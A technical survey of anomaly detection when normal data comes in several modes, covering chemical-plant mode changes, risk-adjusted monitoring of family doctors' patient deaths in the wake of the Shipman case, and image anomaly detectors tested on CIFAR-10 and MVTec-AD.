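Even with correct labels, a change of mode can still cause false alarms, because it takes time and reference data from steady operation contain no readings from the transition. Suppose the two-setting machine moves steadily from 0 to 10 over an hour, with a reading every three minutes. Ignoring noise, the readings rise in steps of 0.5. With 99% limits, the nine readings from 3 to 7 lie outside both modes, so a routine changeover causes almost half an hour of alarms.

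When a plant with dozens of measurements changes modes, the measurements need not move in a straight line from their old values to their new ones. A feed valve moves quickly, while temperatures and liquid levels take longer to settle. For a while the plant has the feeds of the new mode and the temperatures of the old one, a combination that might well indicate a fault during steady operation. Changing the mode label earlier or later doesn't solve the problem, because this combination belongs to neither mode.

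An engineer can suppress such alarms by waiting for several in a row. In one experiment, Tan counted a fault as detected only after 20 consecutive readings over the limit, which took one minute at one reading every three seconds. With a reading every three minutes, the same rule would suppress the alarms from the changeover above but delay every real alarm by about an hour. The engineer could instead mute alarms during scheduled changeovers, but might then miss a fault that starts during one.

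Including transitions in the reference data can also hide faults. If the baseline accepts every value between 0 and 10, the machine could get stuck at 5 without raising an alarm. A Gaussian mixture would miss this because, like the K-chart, it ignores the order of the readings. Some methods don't cover transitions. *Monitoring multimode processes* (2020), for example, assumes that a plant moves quickly from one steady state to another.

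### An alarm from an unseen mode

A plant may also move to a mode that is missing from the reference data. *Benchmarking Domain Adaptation for Chemical Processes on the Tennessee Eastman Process* (2023) warns that a model trained on five of the plant's modes may not work on the sixth. How much accuracy is lost depends on the mode. In *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026), a classifier that had not been adapted to the mode under test correctly identified the plant's condition, either healthy or one of 28 faults, 89% of the time in Mode 3 but only 67% in Mode 2.

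A detector trained only on normal readings usually alarms continuously when the plant enters a mode that was not in its training data. *Statistical monitoring of processes with multiple operating modes* (Tan, Cong and colleagues, 2019) treats such an alarm as a sign of either a fault or a new mode, and updates the model in the second case. The journal version, *An on-line framework for monitoring nonlinear processes with multiple operating modes* (Tan, Cong and colleagues, 2020), updates the model only if an operator confirms that the new mode is healthy.

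Tan's thesis describes a test of this procedure on a pilot-scale rig that sends air and water through pipes. The initial model used two modes, both with a water flow of 0.1 kilograms per second. At reading 501, the rig switched to a third mode with a higher water flow, and the anomaly score rose above its limit. At reading 700, about ten minutes later, the operator accepted the new mode. The program added the new readings to the reference data, clustered all the data again without a preset number of clusters, and retrained the model. The score immediately fell back below the limit.

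A second new mode with less air caused another alarm around reading 1,224, and the operator accepted that mode too. After reading 1,417, the researchers slowly closed a valve on the air line to imitate a blockage. The updated model raised a new alarm before the change was visible in plots of the individual measurements. Without the updates, the alarm would have been on since reading 1,224, so the blockage would not have changed it. A short burst of false alarms still occurred around reading 1,100, when the rig moved from the first new mode to one of the original modes.

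Both the second new mode and the blockage reduced the supply of air. The new mode was legitimate because someone had chosen it, but that choice does not appear in the rig's measurements. Tan concludes that an algorithm cannot tell a new healthy mode from a fault without expert knowledge of the plant. An operator can check whether anyone ordered the change, compare the controller settings with the production schedule, send a sample of the product to the laboratory or go and look at the valve. If the operator does not confirm a new mode, Tan's procedure treats the alarm as a fault.

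Zheng and colleagues' method leaves out this step. It automatically treats any window that resembles no known mode as a new normal mode. They tested it on a change between two healthy modes, where this was correct, but a severe fault could also produce an unfamiliar window, which the method would then add to the list of normal modes.

Liu shows how an update can hide a fault. In a simulation of four connected water tanks, two tanks developed small leaks. Liu then updated the PCA model with readings from the leaking system, and Q fell back within its limits, so it no longer indicated a fault. But the distance from the center of the original mode stayed above its limit, because Liu had kept a separate record of that mode. An engineer who adds a mode should therefore keep the old ones unchanged, to compare later readings with them.

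Tan's procedure depends on the operator correctly judging whether a new mode is healthy. The test replayed recorded data in which the healthy periods were already known, so it could not measure how often a real operator would accept a fault by mistake. Waiting longer before accepting a mode gives the operator more evidence but prolongs the alarm, and a fault that starts during the wait may go unnoticed.

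### False alarms in a rare mode

Even a model that includes every mode can flag every reading from a rare one, as the K-chart could. For example, suppose a machine spends 99.5% of its time in a main mode, where readings have a mean of 0, and 0.5% in a rare mode, where they have a mean of 20. Readings in both modes are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. An engineer who knows the exact density of normal readings flags the 1% of readings with the lowest density.

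At the center of the rare mode, the density is 0.005 × 0.399, or about 0.002. The cutoff that flags 1% of all readings is about 0.0078, nearly four times as high. Even the most typical reading in the rare mode therefore has a density below the cutoff, so the detector flags the whole mode. These readings account for half of the 1%, and the other half comes from the main mode, where the detector flags readings more than 2.8 standard deviations from the mean. The overall false-alarm rate is exactly 1%, as the engineer intended.

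The imbalance is still large for modes that are less rare. The table shows the same calculation with different shares.

| Smaller mode's share of readings | False-alarm rate in larger mode | False-alarm rate in smaller mode | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 100% | 1% |
| 2% | 0.3% | 34% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 5.8% | 1% |
| 50% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

For a plant that runs all year, 0.5% of the time is about 44 hours. If the plant makes a special product in a single run of that length and takes a reading every three minutes, all 876 readings raise alarms. The operators would probably switch the detector off during that run, leaving the plant unmonitored in the mode they have the least experience with.

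A separate threshold for each mode avoids this. Islam and Carden set each mode's threshold at the 95th percentile of its reconstruction errors on normal data. Yu and Qin's index has the same effect when modes are well separated, because it compares a reading with others from its own mode. A reading of 20 almost certainly belongs to the rare mode and lies at its center, so its index is about 0. The index flags about 1% of the readings in each mode, however rare the mode is.

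Separate thresholds can also make a detector more sensitive. In another of Tan's tests, a standard Gaussian-kernel method used one limit for both modes of the rig, although its scores varied more in one mode than in the other. The more variable mode raised the limit, so the method took about 42 minutes to detect an air blockage in the steadier mode. Tan kept a single limit but introduced a kernel that used each mode's own covariance, which made the scores comparable and detected the blockage after 26 minutes.

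All of these approaches need enough data from each mode. If 0.5% of Yu's 4,500 training readings had come from one mode, that mode would have had about 22 readings of 33 variables. A covariance matrix for 33 variables has 561 separate entries. An estimate from 22 readings has no inverse, and the Mahalanobis distance requires one, so the distance would be undefined. Yu's method adds a small number to the diagonal of the matrix, which makes the calculation possible but doesn't supply the missing information.

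Setting the threshold takes data too. With 1,000 independent normal readings, an engineer can estimate a false-alarm rate of 1% to within about 0.3 percentage points (one standard error). With 100 readings, the standard error is as large as the rate itself. If the plant records one reading every three minutes and spends 0.5% of its time in a mode, collecting 1,000 readings in that mode takes about 417 days. Consecutive readings also tend to be similar, so they provide less information than independent ones.

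Liu's limit for each mode depends on the number of reference readings. With two principal components and a 99% limit, the T² limit is 9.8 for a mode with 100 readings and 19.5 for a mode with 10. The higher limit allows for uncertainty about the mode's center and spread, but it also means that a fault in the rarer mode must be larger to raise an alarm.

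## Monitoring deaths among patients of different doctors

A chemical plant has a handful of modes and may record thousands of readings in each, whereas a health service has tens of thousands of doctors, and a typical family doctor may have only a few dozen patients die in a year. Death rates also differ between doctors for innocent reasons. One doctor may look after a nursing home, while another serves a new housing estate full of young families.

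Harold Shipman, a general practitioner (GP, or family doctor) in the north of England, murdered patients, most of them older women, from 1975 until his arrest in 1998. A public inquiry confirmed 215 victims and counted another 45 as probable (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004, *Shipman's statistical legacy*). Nobody monitored death rates among GPs' patients at the time. Statisticians have since used old records to work out when a control chart would have flagged Shipman and how many innocent doctors it would also have flagged.

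### Predicting each doctor's deaths

A raw count of deaths depends heavily on the age and health of a doctor's patients. Risk adjustment accounts for this by comparing the observed deaths, O, with the number expected for those patients, E. The statistician David Spiegelhalter explained the method to the Thirlwall Inquiry (2025), which examined the deaths of babies at a hospital in Chester. To calculate E for a GP, statisticians apply the death rates of the surrounding community to the ages and sexes of the GP's patients.

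Suppose 0.3% of people under 65 and 5% of older people die each year. A doctor with 1,500 younger patients and 500 older ones should expect 4.5 + 25 = 29.5 deaths a year, while a doctor with the opposite mix should expect 76.5. The expected number of deaths, E, is therefore a baseline that depends on the ages of a doctor's patients.

The simplest chart plots the running total of observed minus expected deaths (O − E). In a 2001 review, Richard Baker counted the death certificates that Shipman had signed for people who died at home or in his practice, and estimated the expected number from the certificates of other local GPs. By 1998, the running total for patients aged 65 or over had reached 175 excess deaths among women and 49 among men. Spiegelhalter and Best note that this was almost exactly the number of victims of that age whom the inquiry confirmed a year after Baker's review.

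This plot has no limit that shows when to act. Testing every doctor once a year would not solve the problem, because the false alarms add up. If each test has a 5% chance of flagging a normal doctor, 64% of normal doctors will fail at least one test in 20 years.

### The risk-adjusted CUSUM

The ordinary CUSUM deals with repeated testing, but it treats all patients alike. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) adapts it so that each patient's effect on the chart depends on that patient's risk. The paper uses records of 6,994 heart operations at one British center between 1992 and 1998, with 461 deaths within 30 days.

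The first two years, with 2,218 operations, served as reference data. Before each operation, the surgical team had recorded a Parsonnet score, which combines risk factors such as age, diabetes and kidney function. Steiner and colleagues fitted a formula that turns this score into a probability of death, p:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = −3.68 + 0.077 × Parsonnet score

A patient with a score of 0 has a 2.5% risk of death, and a patient with the highest recorded score, 71, has an 86% risk.

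The chart tests whether the odds of death, p/(1 − p), have doubled. Doubling the odds changes a patient's risk from p to 2p/(1 + p). After each operation, the chart adds a weight W, which is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the outcome if the odds have doubled, divided by its probability if they have not. This gives

W = ln[2/(1 + p)] if the patient dies, and W = −ln(1 + p) if the patient survives

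X(t) = max[0, X(t−1) + W(t)]

where X(t) is the chart's value after patient t. The death of a patient with a Parsonnet score of 0 adds 0.67, and the survival of such a patient subtracts only 0.024. For a patient with a score of 50, whose risk is about 54%, a death adds 0.26 and survival subtracts 0.43. An alarm occurs when X reaches 4.5. Starting from zero, that would take seven consecutive deaths among the lowest-risk patients, or 18 among patients with a score of 50.

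With this limit, the chart raises a false alarm about once in 9,600 patients, or once every nine years at this center. If the odds of death double, it raises an alarm after 215 patients on average. A CUSUM of plain observed minus expected deaths, set to the same false-alarm frequency, takes 485. When nothing is wrong, its weights average zero, so it rises by chance more often and needs a higher limit than the risk-adjusted CUSUM, whose weights average less than zero and tend to bring the chart back down. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, also found that the risk-adjusted CUSUM performed much better than the running total of observed and expected deaths.

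Adjusting for patients' risk changed the results for trainee surgeons and for one experienced surgeon. Only 2.5% of the trainees' patients died, and an unadjusted CUSUM chart signaled in March 1995 that the trainees were doing better than their colleagues. The risk-adjusted chart gave no such signal because the trainees had been given easier cases. In late 1994, the unadjusted chart signaled excess deaths for the experienced surgeon, who had high-risk patients, but the risk-adjusted chart did not.

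Even the adjusted comparison favors the trainees somewhat. If an operation ran into serious difficulty, a senior surgeon took over, and the center counted the case as the senior surgeon's. The formula accounts for the patient's condition before the operation but not for why the case changed hands.

### A sequential test of Shipman's record

*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied a related method to Shipman's patients aged 65 and over. A sequential probability ratio test also adds up the logarithms of probability ratios, but it doesn't reset negative totals to zero. The analyst concludes that the death rate is too high if the total reaches an upper limit, and that it is acceptable if the total reaches a lower limit.

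The calculation is simple if deaths follow a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events and has a variance equal to its mean. To test whether the death rate has doubled, the analyst computes

L = O × ln 2 − E

so each death adds 0.69 and each expected death subtracts 1. The upper limit is ln[(1 − β)/α], where α is the chance of flagging a doctor with a normal death rate and β is the chance of clearing one whose rate has doubled. If both are 1%, the limit is 4.6. If both are one in a million, it is 13.8. With a doubled death rate, L reaches the stricter limit after about 36 deaths more than expected, on average.

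*Witness Statement of Professor Sir David Spiegelhalter* (Spiegelhalter, 2024) reports a similar result from plotting the test for Shipman with limits of this kind. The test could have raised an alarm in 1985, after about 40 deaths and with a very low error rate, but Shipman went on to kill for another 13 years.

In the 2003 analysis, however, the alarm came in 1985 or 1997, depending on the source of the records and the doctors or population used for comparison. The choice of which deaths to count can also determine whether there is an alarm at all. Suppose a doctor murders 10 patients a year in their homes, where another 10 would have died anyway. If the analyst counts only deaths at home, L rises by 3.9 a year and passes a limit of 9.2 in the third year. If the analyst counts deaths everywhere, with 40 expected and 50 observed each year, L falls by 5.3 a year and never reaches the limit.

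The lack of a reset can also delay detection. Suppose 20 of a doctor's patients are expected to die each year, and about that many do for five years. L falls to about −31, unless the analyst restarts the test when L crosses the lower limit. If the death rate then doubles, L takes about four years to get back to zero. A CUSUM would be at or close to zero when the rate doubled.

### A trial on 1,009 family doctors

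These analyses started with a known murderer. The Shipman Inquiry also commissioned a pilot study from Imperial College London to find out what would happen if someone monitored ordinary GPs. *Following Shipman* (Aylin, Best and colleagues, 2003) charted annual deaths for 1,009 GPs, including Shipman, in five English health authorities from 1993 to 1999.

Aylin and colleagues had only rough information about patients' ages and almost none about their health. Even after they adjusted for age, the doctors' death rates varied more than 30-fold, so they widened the expected range to allow for unmeasured differences between patients. They then converted each doctor's yearly deaths to a standardized score and entered the scores into a CUSUM.

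Thirty-three doctors, including Shipman, crossed the threshold on a chart designed to detect a rise of two standard deviations. Twelve, again including Shipman, crossed the threshold on a chart designed to detect a rise of four. Spiegelhalter told the Thirlwall Inquiry that the other 11 had all triggered the alarm before Shipman.

Edile Murdoch, a consultant in newborn care, told the Thirlwall Inquiry that the pilot's chart would have flagged Shipman about 18 months before anyone raised concerns. It could not have matched the 1985 alarm, because its data began in 1993. The chart's design may have delayed it further. According to *Could maths have caught Shipman?* (Thomas, 2003), Shipman had about 10 more deaths a year than expected in the early 1990s, a score of 1.7. By 1998 he had nearly 40 more than expected, a score of 6.6. A CUSUM designed to detect a rise of four standard deviations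 normally subtracts two from each score, so scores of 1.7 would never accumulate. One designed to detect a rise of two subtracts only one, so the same scores would build up from year to year.

For the more sensitive chart, Aylin and colleagues estimated 97% successful detection and a 5% false-alarm rate. Spiegelhalter and Best describe this kind of false-alarm rate as the share of alarms that are incorrect, which would mean fewer than two of the 33. But the calculation counts an alarm as correct if the doctor's underlying death rate is high, whatever the reason. Aylin and colleagues thought that poor data and patients in nursing homes or hospices probably explained most of the additional alarms. When used to detect murderers, the stricter chart had a precision of one in 12.

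Five of the 11 other doctors on the stricter chart worked in West Sussex. In *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates*, Billett, Kendall and Old (2005) examined the year in which each doctor's chart had crossed the threshold. They recalculated the expected deaths using sex and finer age groups, which the pilot's data had not allowed. The five doctors still had 45% to 139% more deaths than expected.

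More than a third of these deaths occurred in nursing homes, compared with about a tenth nationally. The doctors with the largest share of nursing-home deaths also had the highest patient death rates. One doctor had few patients die in nursing homes, but more than half of the deaths among that doctor's patients were in residential homes for the elderly.

Two experienced GPs then read the notes of 153 patients for whom the five doctors had signed death certificates. In 114 cases, at least one reviewer would also have signed. In the other 39, neither was sure, mainly because the notes had too little detail. Only one of these records had adequate information about the patient's final illness or most recent care. Billett and colleagues found no evidence of poor care or negligence, and concluded that large numbers of nursing-home patients were the most likely explanation. The inquiry into the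 five doctors cost several thousand pounds, including staff time.

### When practices differ for unknown reasons

A national system would have to set its limits before anyone had looked for factors like the nursing homes that investigators found in West Sussex. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes how to allow for unmeasured differences, which statisticians call overdispersion.

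Suppose a practice expects 20 deaths in a year and has 32. If the only variation is Poisson, the standard deviation is √20, or about 4.5, and the score is 12/4.5 = 2.7. Now suppose that practices' true death rates also differ by 25% (one standard deviation) for innocent reasons. For this practice, 25% is five deaths. The two sources of variation are independent, so their variances add:

score = (O − E)/√[E + (0.25E)²] = 12/√(20 + 25) = 1.8

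A score of 2.7 would ordinarily prompt someone to look at the practice, because chance alone would produce a score that high in only about one practice in 300. Chance would produce a score of 1.8 or more in about one in 28.

The allowance matters more in large practices. The table shows what happens when deaths are always 60% above the expected number.

| Expected deaths | Observed deaths | Score with Poisson variation only | Score with 25% extra variation |
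|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 80 | 128 | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| 200 | 320 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| 2,000 | 3,200 | 26.8 | 2.4 |

In a large practice, chance variation becomes negligible, but the 25% variation from innocent differences remains, so the score can never exceed 60/25 = 2.4, however many deaths the analyst counts. Adding up several years of data doesn't raise this limit if the innocent differences persist, as they usually would when a doctor's list includes a nursing home.

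Counting deaths by practice also makes a single harmful doctor harder to find. British patients have registered with practices rather than individual doctors since 2004. If the 12 extra deaths occurred in a five-doctor practice where 100 deaths were expected, the Poisson score would be 1.2, or 0.4 with 25% extra variation. *Detection and management of outliers* (2017), the Healthcare Quality Improvement Partnership's guidance for national clinical audits, covers hospitals and general practices but not individual practitioners.

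### Too little adjustment and too much

If statisticians ignore innocent differences in death rates between practices, they will flag many ordinary doctors. Suppose the true rates have a standard deviation of 25% of the average, and the upper limit is set at three sigma based on Poisson variation alone. Each year, about 2.3% of innocent practices that expect 20 deaths will exceed the limit, as will 21% of those that expect 200. The problem grows with the number of deaths because larger counts make innocent differences easier to detect.

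Even the pilot's stricter chart, which allowed for extra variation, would have flagged many doctors nationally. If the 27,000 GPs in England and Wales had triggered it as often as the 1,009 in the study, it would have raised about 320 alarms in seven years. Spiegelhalter helped design a system for the hospital regulator that tracked at least 10,000 mortality indicators. It flagged only the most extreme results, because flagging the top 2.5% would have produced about 250 alerts at a time.

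Too much adjustment can hide real harm. In the practice with 20 expected deaths, a three-sigma limit based on Poisson variation alone triggers an alarm at 34 deaths. The 25% allowance raises that threshold to 41, so a murderer could kill seven more patients in a year without triggering the alarm.

The allowance comes from the differences between practices, some of which may be due to bad care. Spiegelhalter and colleagues list real differences in quality and poor risk adjustment among the causes of overdispersion. If the analyst assumes that none of the spread comes from bad care, common kinds of bad care become part of the baseline.

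A few extreme cases can also widen the limits. Suppose 99 practices have scores with an average square of 1, and one practice has a score of 10. The average square for all 100 is then about 2. Dividing every score by the square root of that average lowers the extreme practice's score from 10 to 7.1. To reduce this effect, Spiegelhalter and colleagues first Winsorize the scores, which means replacing the highest and lowest with less extreme values. For instance, each score in the top tenth might be replaced with the value at the edge of that tenth. Winsorizing reduces the effect of a few outliers, but it doesn't help when poor care is widespread.

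The form of the allowance can also change which hospitals are flagged. Spiegelhalter and colleagues compared deaths after emergency admission at 168 hospital trusts in the third quarter of 2006. One adjustment multiplied the width of every trust's limits by the same factor, and the other added a fixed amount of variation between trusts, as in the 25% example. Mid Staffordshire was outside the 99.8% limits only with the second adjustment. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes how CUSUM alerts later helped to trigger an investigation there, which found severe failings in emergency care.

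Adjusting for measured risk factors can also hide harm if the harm affects those factors. Shipman killed many patients in their own homes, so adjusting for the share of deaths at home would have made his record look more normal. Adjusting for a doctor's past death rate could also have hidden some of the harm, because Shipman had been killing since 1975 and his earlier murders would have raised the number of deaths expected later. A chart might still have detected the sharp rise in the 1990s.

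Doctors may also influence the risk scores. Steiner and colleagues point out that the Parsonnet score leaves out lung disease and how hard a patient's arteries are to operate on, partly because a surgeon could exaggerate them, knowingly or not. If a surgeon's judgment raised a patient's estimated risk from 2.5% to 54%, a death would add 0.26 to the chart instead of 0.67, and survival would subtract 0.43 instead of 0.024. A surgeon who did this regularly would appear to do better than predicted.

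Nursing homes create the same difficulty in monitoring GPs. Adjusting for them would have prevented many of the pilot's false alarms, but Billett and colleagues warn that care in nursing homes can be poor, so a high death rate there may reflect bad care. To judge whether a rate was too high, they would have needed to know how many deaths to expect among residents. They could not calculate a death rate for these patients because the patient register did not show who lived in a nursing home.

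## Image models trained on many normal categories

The charts for chemical plants and family doctors use measurements that someone chose in advance, such as a temperature or a count of deaths. A 32-by-32-pixel color photograph has 3,072 brightness values, and none of them alone shows whether the picture contains a cat. Image researchers therefore use a neural network to turn each picture into a shorter list of numbers, called features, and look for anomalies in these features.

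Many of their tests use CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten categories: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Each category has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. The researchers choose some categories as normal, train a detector on those, and treat test images from the other categories as anomalies. This gives them plenty of anomalies for calculating an AUROC.

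### Deep SVDD

Classical SVDD, the basis of the K-chart, encloses the reference data in a sphere after a fixed kernel transformation. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, replaced the kernel with a neural network and called the method Deep SVDD. The network turns an image x into features φ(x; W), where W stands for the network's weights. Training adjusts the weights to minimize

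(1/n) Σ ‖φ(x(i); W) − c‖² + (λ/2)‖W‖²

The first term is the average squared distance of the n training images from a center c, and the second penalizes large weights. The anomaly score of a new image is its squared distance from c. To bring all the training images close to one point, the network has to extract what they have in common, so an image without those features should land farther from c.

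A network could also reach a distance of zero by ignoring the image and always producing the center c, which would give every anomaly a score of zero too. Setting all the weights to zero would have this effect if training could move c, so Ruff and colleagues fixed c at the untrained network's average output. They also removed the constant terms that networks normally add in each layer, because a network can use them to produce c for any image.

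With one CIFAR-10 category treated as normal, Deep SVDD's AUROC ranged from 0.51 for birds to 0.76 for ships and averaged 0.648. Classical SVDD had the same average, but Ruff and colleagues gave it a small advantage by using some test images to choose its kernel width. Deep SVDD did much better on handwritten digits, averaging 0.948.

The classical method beat Deep SVDD on deer, frogs and trucks. Ruff and colleagues noticed that most truck pictures divide horizontally into street and sky, and that deer and frog pictures have similar overall colors. A detector can apparently have some success on these categories by recognizing the background.

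### One normal category or nine

In the older test design, the detector trains on a single category, such as 5,000 images of airplanes, and the test contains 1,000 airplane images and 9,000 images from other categories. In the all-but-one design, nine categories are normal. The detector trains on their 45,000 images without category labels, and the test contains 9,000 normal images and 1,000 from the remaining category. Researchers usually repeat either design ten times, once for each category, and average the results.

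The all-but-one design is closer to most real uses, where normal things come in several kinds and anomalies are a minority. Singh, Luo and Li (2021), in *Multi-Class Anomaly Detection*, give the example of a roadside bin that must accept glass, cans and plastic but reject other trash. But *Deep Convolutional Large-Margin ℓp-SVDD for Visual Anomaly Detection* (2026) still describes the one-category test as the standard setting.

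Anomalies are easier to detect when only one category is normal. Almost everything in a picture of a cat is unfamiliar to a detector trained only on airplanes, but if dogs, deer and horses are normal too, its training images already include fur, four legs and grass.

Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen (2020), in *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection*, measured the difference with a method they called DN2, which involves no training on the normal images at all. It takes a network that other researchers had trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and stores the features of every reference image. A new image with features f(y) gets the score

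d(y) = (1/k) Σ ‖f − f(y)‖²

where the sum covers the k closest reference images. Two neighbors usually worked best. Because the method has no center, an image that falls in the gap between two categories still gets a high score.

They compared DN2 with an earlier method called Geometric. Geometric alters normal images in 72 ways, for instance by rotating and shifting them, and trains a network to identify which alteration was applied. If the network does badly on a new image, the method treats the image as an anomaly.

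With one normal category, Geometric had an average AUROC of 0.860 and DN2 had 0.925. In the all-but-one test, Geometric fell to 0.617 and DN2 to 0.717. On CIFAR-100, whose 100 categories the researchers merged into 20, Geometric fell from 0.787 to 0.573 and DN2 from 0.893 to 0.710.

Bergman and colleagues think Geometric fails because it relies on the network doing badly on unfamiliar images. A network trained on nine varied categories can also recognize a rotated picture of the tenth. DN2 has no such network, and its performance probably fell for the simpler reason that the nearest neighbors of a cat image are now dog images.

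Their results also suggest that Deep SVDD's main problem in the one-category test was poor features. When they replaced all of a category's reference images with a single average, DN2's AUROC fell only from 0.925 to 0.919, so one center was almost enough for a category whose images the features already grouped together.

### Finding groups in the normal images

When there are several normal categories, a detector can look for groups in the reference data and draw a boundary around each. *What Is Wrong with One-Class Anomaly Detection?* (Park, Moon and colleagues, 2021) does this with a method called CLAD, which compresses the images, sorts them into clusters and trains a classifier to predict each image's cluster. A new image counts as an anomaly if the classifier's confidence is low for every cluster. The user has to choose the number of clusters.

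The CLAD experiments on CIFAR-10 treated either vehicles or animals as normal and the other group as anomalous. With vehicles as normal, CLAD had an AUROC of 0.749 and Deep SVDD had 0.650. With animals as normal, CLAD had 0.728, an older one-class method had 0.677, and Deep SVDD had 0.527. On German traffic signs, Deep SVDD beat CLAD in three of six tests, so CLAD's clustering did not always help.

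*Multi-Normal Prototypes Learning for Weakly Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) represents normal data by several centers, or prototypes, and bases the anomaly score partly on similarity to the closest one. The researchers applied the method to tables of network traffic, card payments and insurance claims, and also trained on a few labeled anomalies, so their results provide little evidence about images.

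### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors do far better with several normal categories, mostly because they use better features. In *Generalist Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Distillation to Two Heterogeneous Student Networks*, Park, Seo and Kim (2025) train two networks to imitate the output of DINOv2, a large network that learned general features from unlabeled images, on normal images. One imitates its summary of the whole picture and the other its description of small patches. A new image is suspicious if the two networks fail to match DINOv2's output for it.

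The test used CIFAR-10 with five categories as normal and the other five as anomalies, a design halfway between the two older ones. The table lists the results beside the earlier ones. Dinomaly is a method for finding small defects in factory products.

| Method | AUROC with one normal category | With five | With nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD (2018) | 0.648 | – | – |
| Geometric (2018) | 0.860 | – | 0.617 |
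| DN2 (2020) | 0.925 | – | 0.717 |
| Later nearest-neighbor method | 0.977 | 0.921 | – |
| Dinomaly | 0.904 | 0.715 | – |
| Park, Seo and Kim (2025) | 0.993 | 0.978 | – |

Every method still performs worse with extra categories, but the best one only slightly. Of the three methods tested with five normal categories, Dinomaly gets worse by the most, probably because it compares small patches, and a patch of a dog may look just like a patch of a cat. Park, Seo and Kim's patch network alone had an AUROC of 0.710, while their whole-picture network alone reached 0.977.

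They also used DINOv2's features in an older method, Transformaly. Its AUROC with five normal categories rose from 0.936 to 0.982, slightly above their own method's.

Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) criticized the all-but-one test in *Testing the Test*. They looked at the nearest neighbors of each CIFAR-10 image, using raw pixels as features, and found that on average 76% belonged to a different category. The figure would be 90% if similarity had nothing to do with category. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of simple pictures of clothing, 24% of neighbors belonged to a different category.

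They then ran the all-but-one test on CIFAR-10 with three simple detectors. In 43% of cases the AUROC was below 0.5, meaning the detector rated the anomalous category as more normal than the normal ones. With features from a small network trained on the normal images, this happened half the time. Reversing the score would not help, because it would improve the results for some categories and worsen them for others, and in real use nobody knows which kind of anomaly will turn up.

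Ascárate and colleagues conclude that researchers should check how much the categories overlap before treating the AUROC as evidence of a general ability to find anomalies. They did not try features from large pretrained networks such as DINOv2, which separate the CIFAR-10 categories much better. Their result therefore depends on the features as well as the images, and a test that makes no sense with raw pixels may be reasonable with DINOv2 features.

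### One detector or one for each category

If the categories have labels, an engineer can train a separate detector for each. Singh and colleagues compared this with training a single detector on all the normal images. With separate detectors, they counted an image as normal if any detector accepted it.

This rule lets errors add up. If nine detectors each wrongly accept 5% of anomalies and their errors are independent, the chance that all nine reject an anomaly is 0.95⁹, or 63%, so the combination accepts 37% of anomalies.

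Stricter thresholds can reduce the share of anomalies accepted, but they also reject more normal images. For the combination to accept only 5% of anomalies, each detector can accept just 0.57%. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, and each detector originally rejected 5% of its own category, the combination would reject about 21% of normal images, up from 3%.

Real detectors' errors are not independent. The dog detector may accept an image of a cat, but the ship detector probably won't. Nine detectors that each accept 5% of anomalies could together accept anywhere from 5%, if they all accept the same ones, to 45%, if they all accept different ones.

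A single detector did better than separate ones in the experiments, but not consistently. Singh and colleagues tested Deep SVDD and DROCC, which trains a network to tell normal images from altered versions of them. On CIFAR-10 with nine normal categories, the AUROC of a single DROCC detector ranged from 0.41 to 0.71 depending on which categories were normal, while that of separate detectors ranged from 0.34 to 0.69. With Deep SVDD, a single detector ranged from 0.31 to 0.68 and separate ones from 0.36 to 0.59, so the separate detectors did better in the worst case.

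Singh and colleagues also offer a proof that a single detector has the higher AUROC. The proof assumes that the single detector's probability for an image is the average of the separate detectors' probabilities, but a network trained on all the categories need not behave that way. The proof also relies on the any-detector rule accepting more images, both normal and anomalous, as categories are added. This is true at a fixed threshold, but AUROC is calculated across all thresholds.

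The paper's best method, DeepMAD, trained a separate detector for each normal category. Each detector treated its own category as normal and the other normal categories as anomalies, so it learned what sets its category apart. With nine normal categories, DeepMAD's AUROC on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. On photographs of five kinds of recyclable objects, with assorted trash as the anomaly, it reached 0.984, compared with about 0.90 for single DROCC and Deep SVDD detectors. When one kind of recyclable object was the anomaly and the other four were normal, DeepMAD averaged 0.697.

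*Interpretable Multi-Hypersphere Deep Anomaly Detection for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses a similar method, which gives each normal category its own sphere and pushes the spheres apart during training. With airplanes and frogs as the normal categories, the method had an AUROC of 0.90, and the next best method had 0.76. These figures are averages of a separate AUROC for each normal category, so they are not comparable with those in the table above.

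Factories often know which product is in front of the camera, so they need to run only that product's detector, and errors from different detectors do not accumulate. Most early methods for finding defects used a separate detector for each product. *Real-IAD Variety* (2025) notes that these methods do not extend well to many products, and a factory with hundreds of products would have to maintain hundreds of models.

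For a long time, replacing separate models for each category with one model reduced accuracy. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports results on MVTec-AD, a set of photographs of 15 kinds of products and materials, some with defects. RD4AD, an earlier method, trains a network to reconstruct the features of normal images and uses the reconstruction error as the anomaly score. Its average AUROC was 0.985 with a model for each kind and 0.946 with one model for all 15. Guo and colleagues explain that a network trained on very varied images may learn to reconstruct defects too, which resembles the explanation for Geometric's failure.

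Their own method, Dinomaly2, deliberately makes reconstruction harder, for instance by switching off random parts of the network during training. It had an AUROC of 0.998 with either separate models or a single one, so the choice no longer affects accuracy, at least on this dataset.

Even when one model covers every product, researchers usually calculate the AUROC for each product separately, which hides differences in the scale of the scores. If normal screws usually score higher than scratched tiles, no single threshold works for both. When Guo and colleagues pooled the scores of all 15 kinds of product, RD4AD's AUROC fell from 0.946 to 0.850, while Dinomaly2's fell only to 0.989. The chemical rig had the same problem when its two modes shared a limit.

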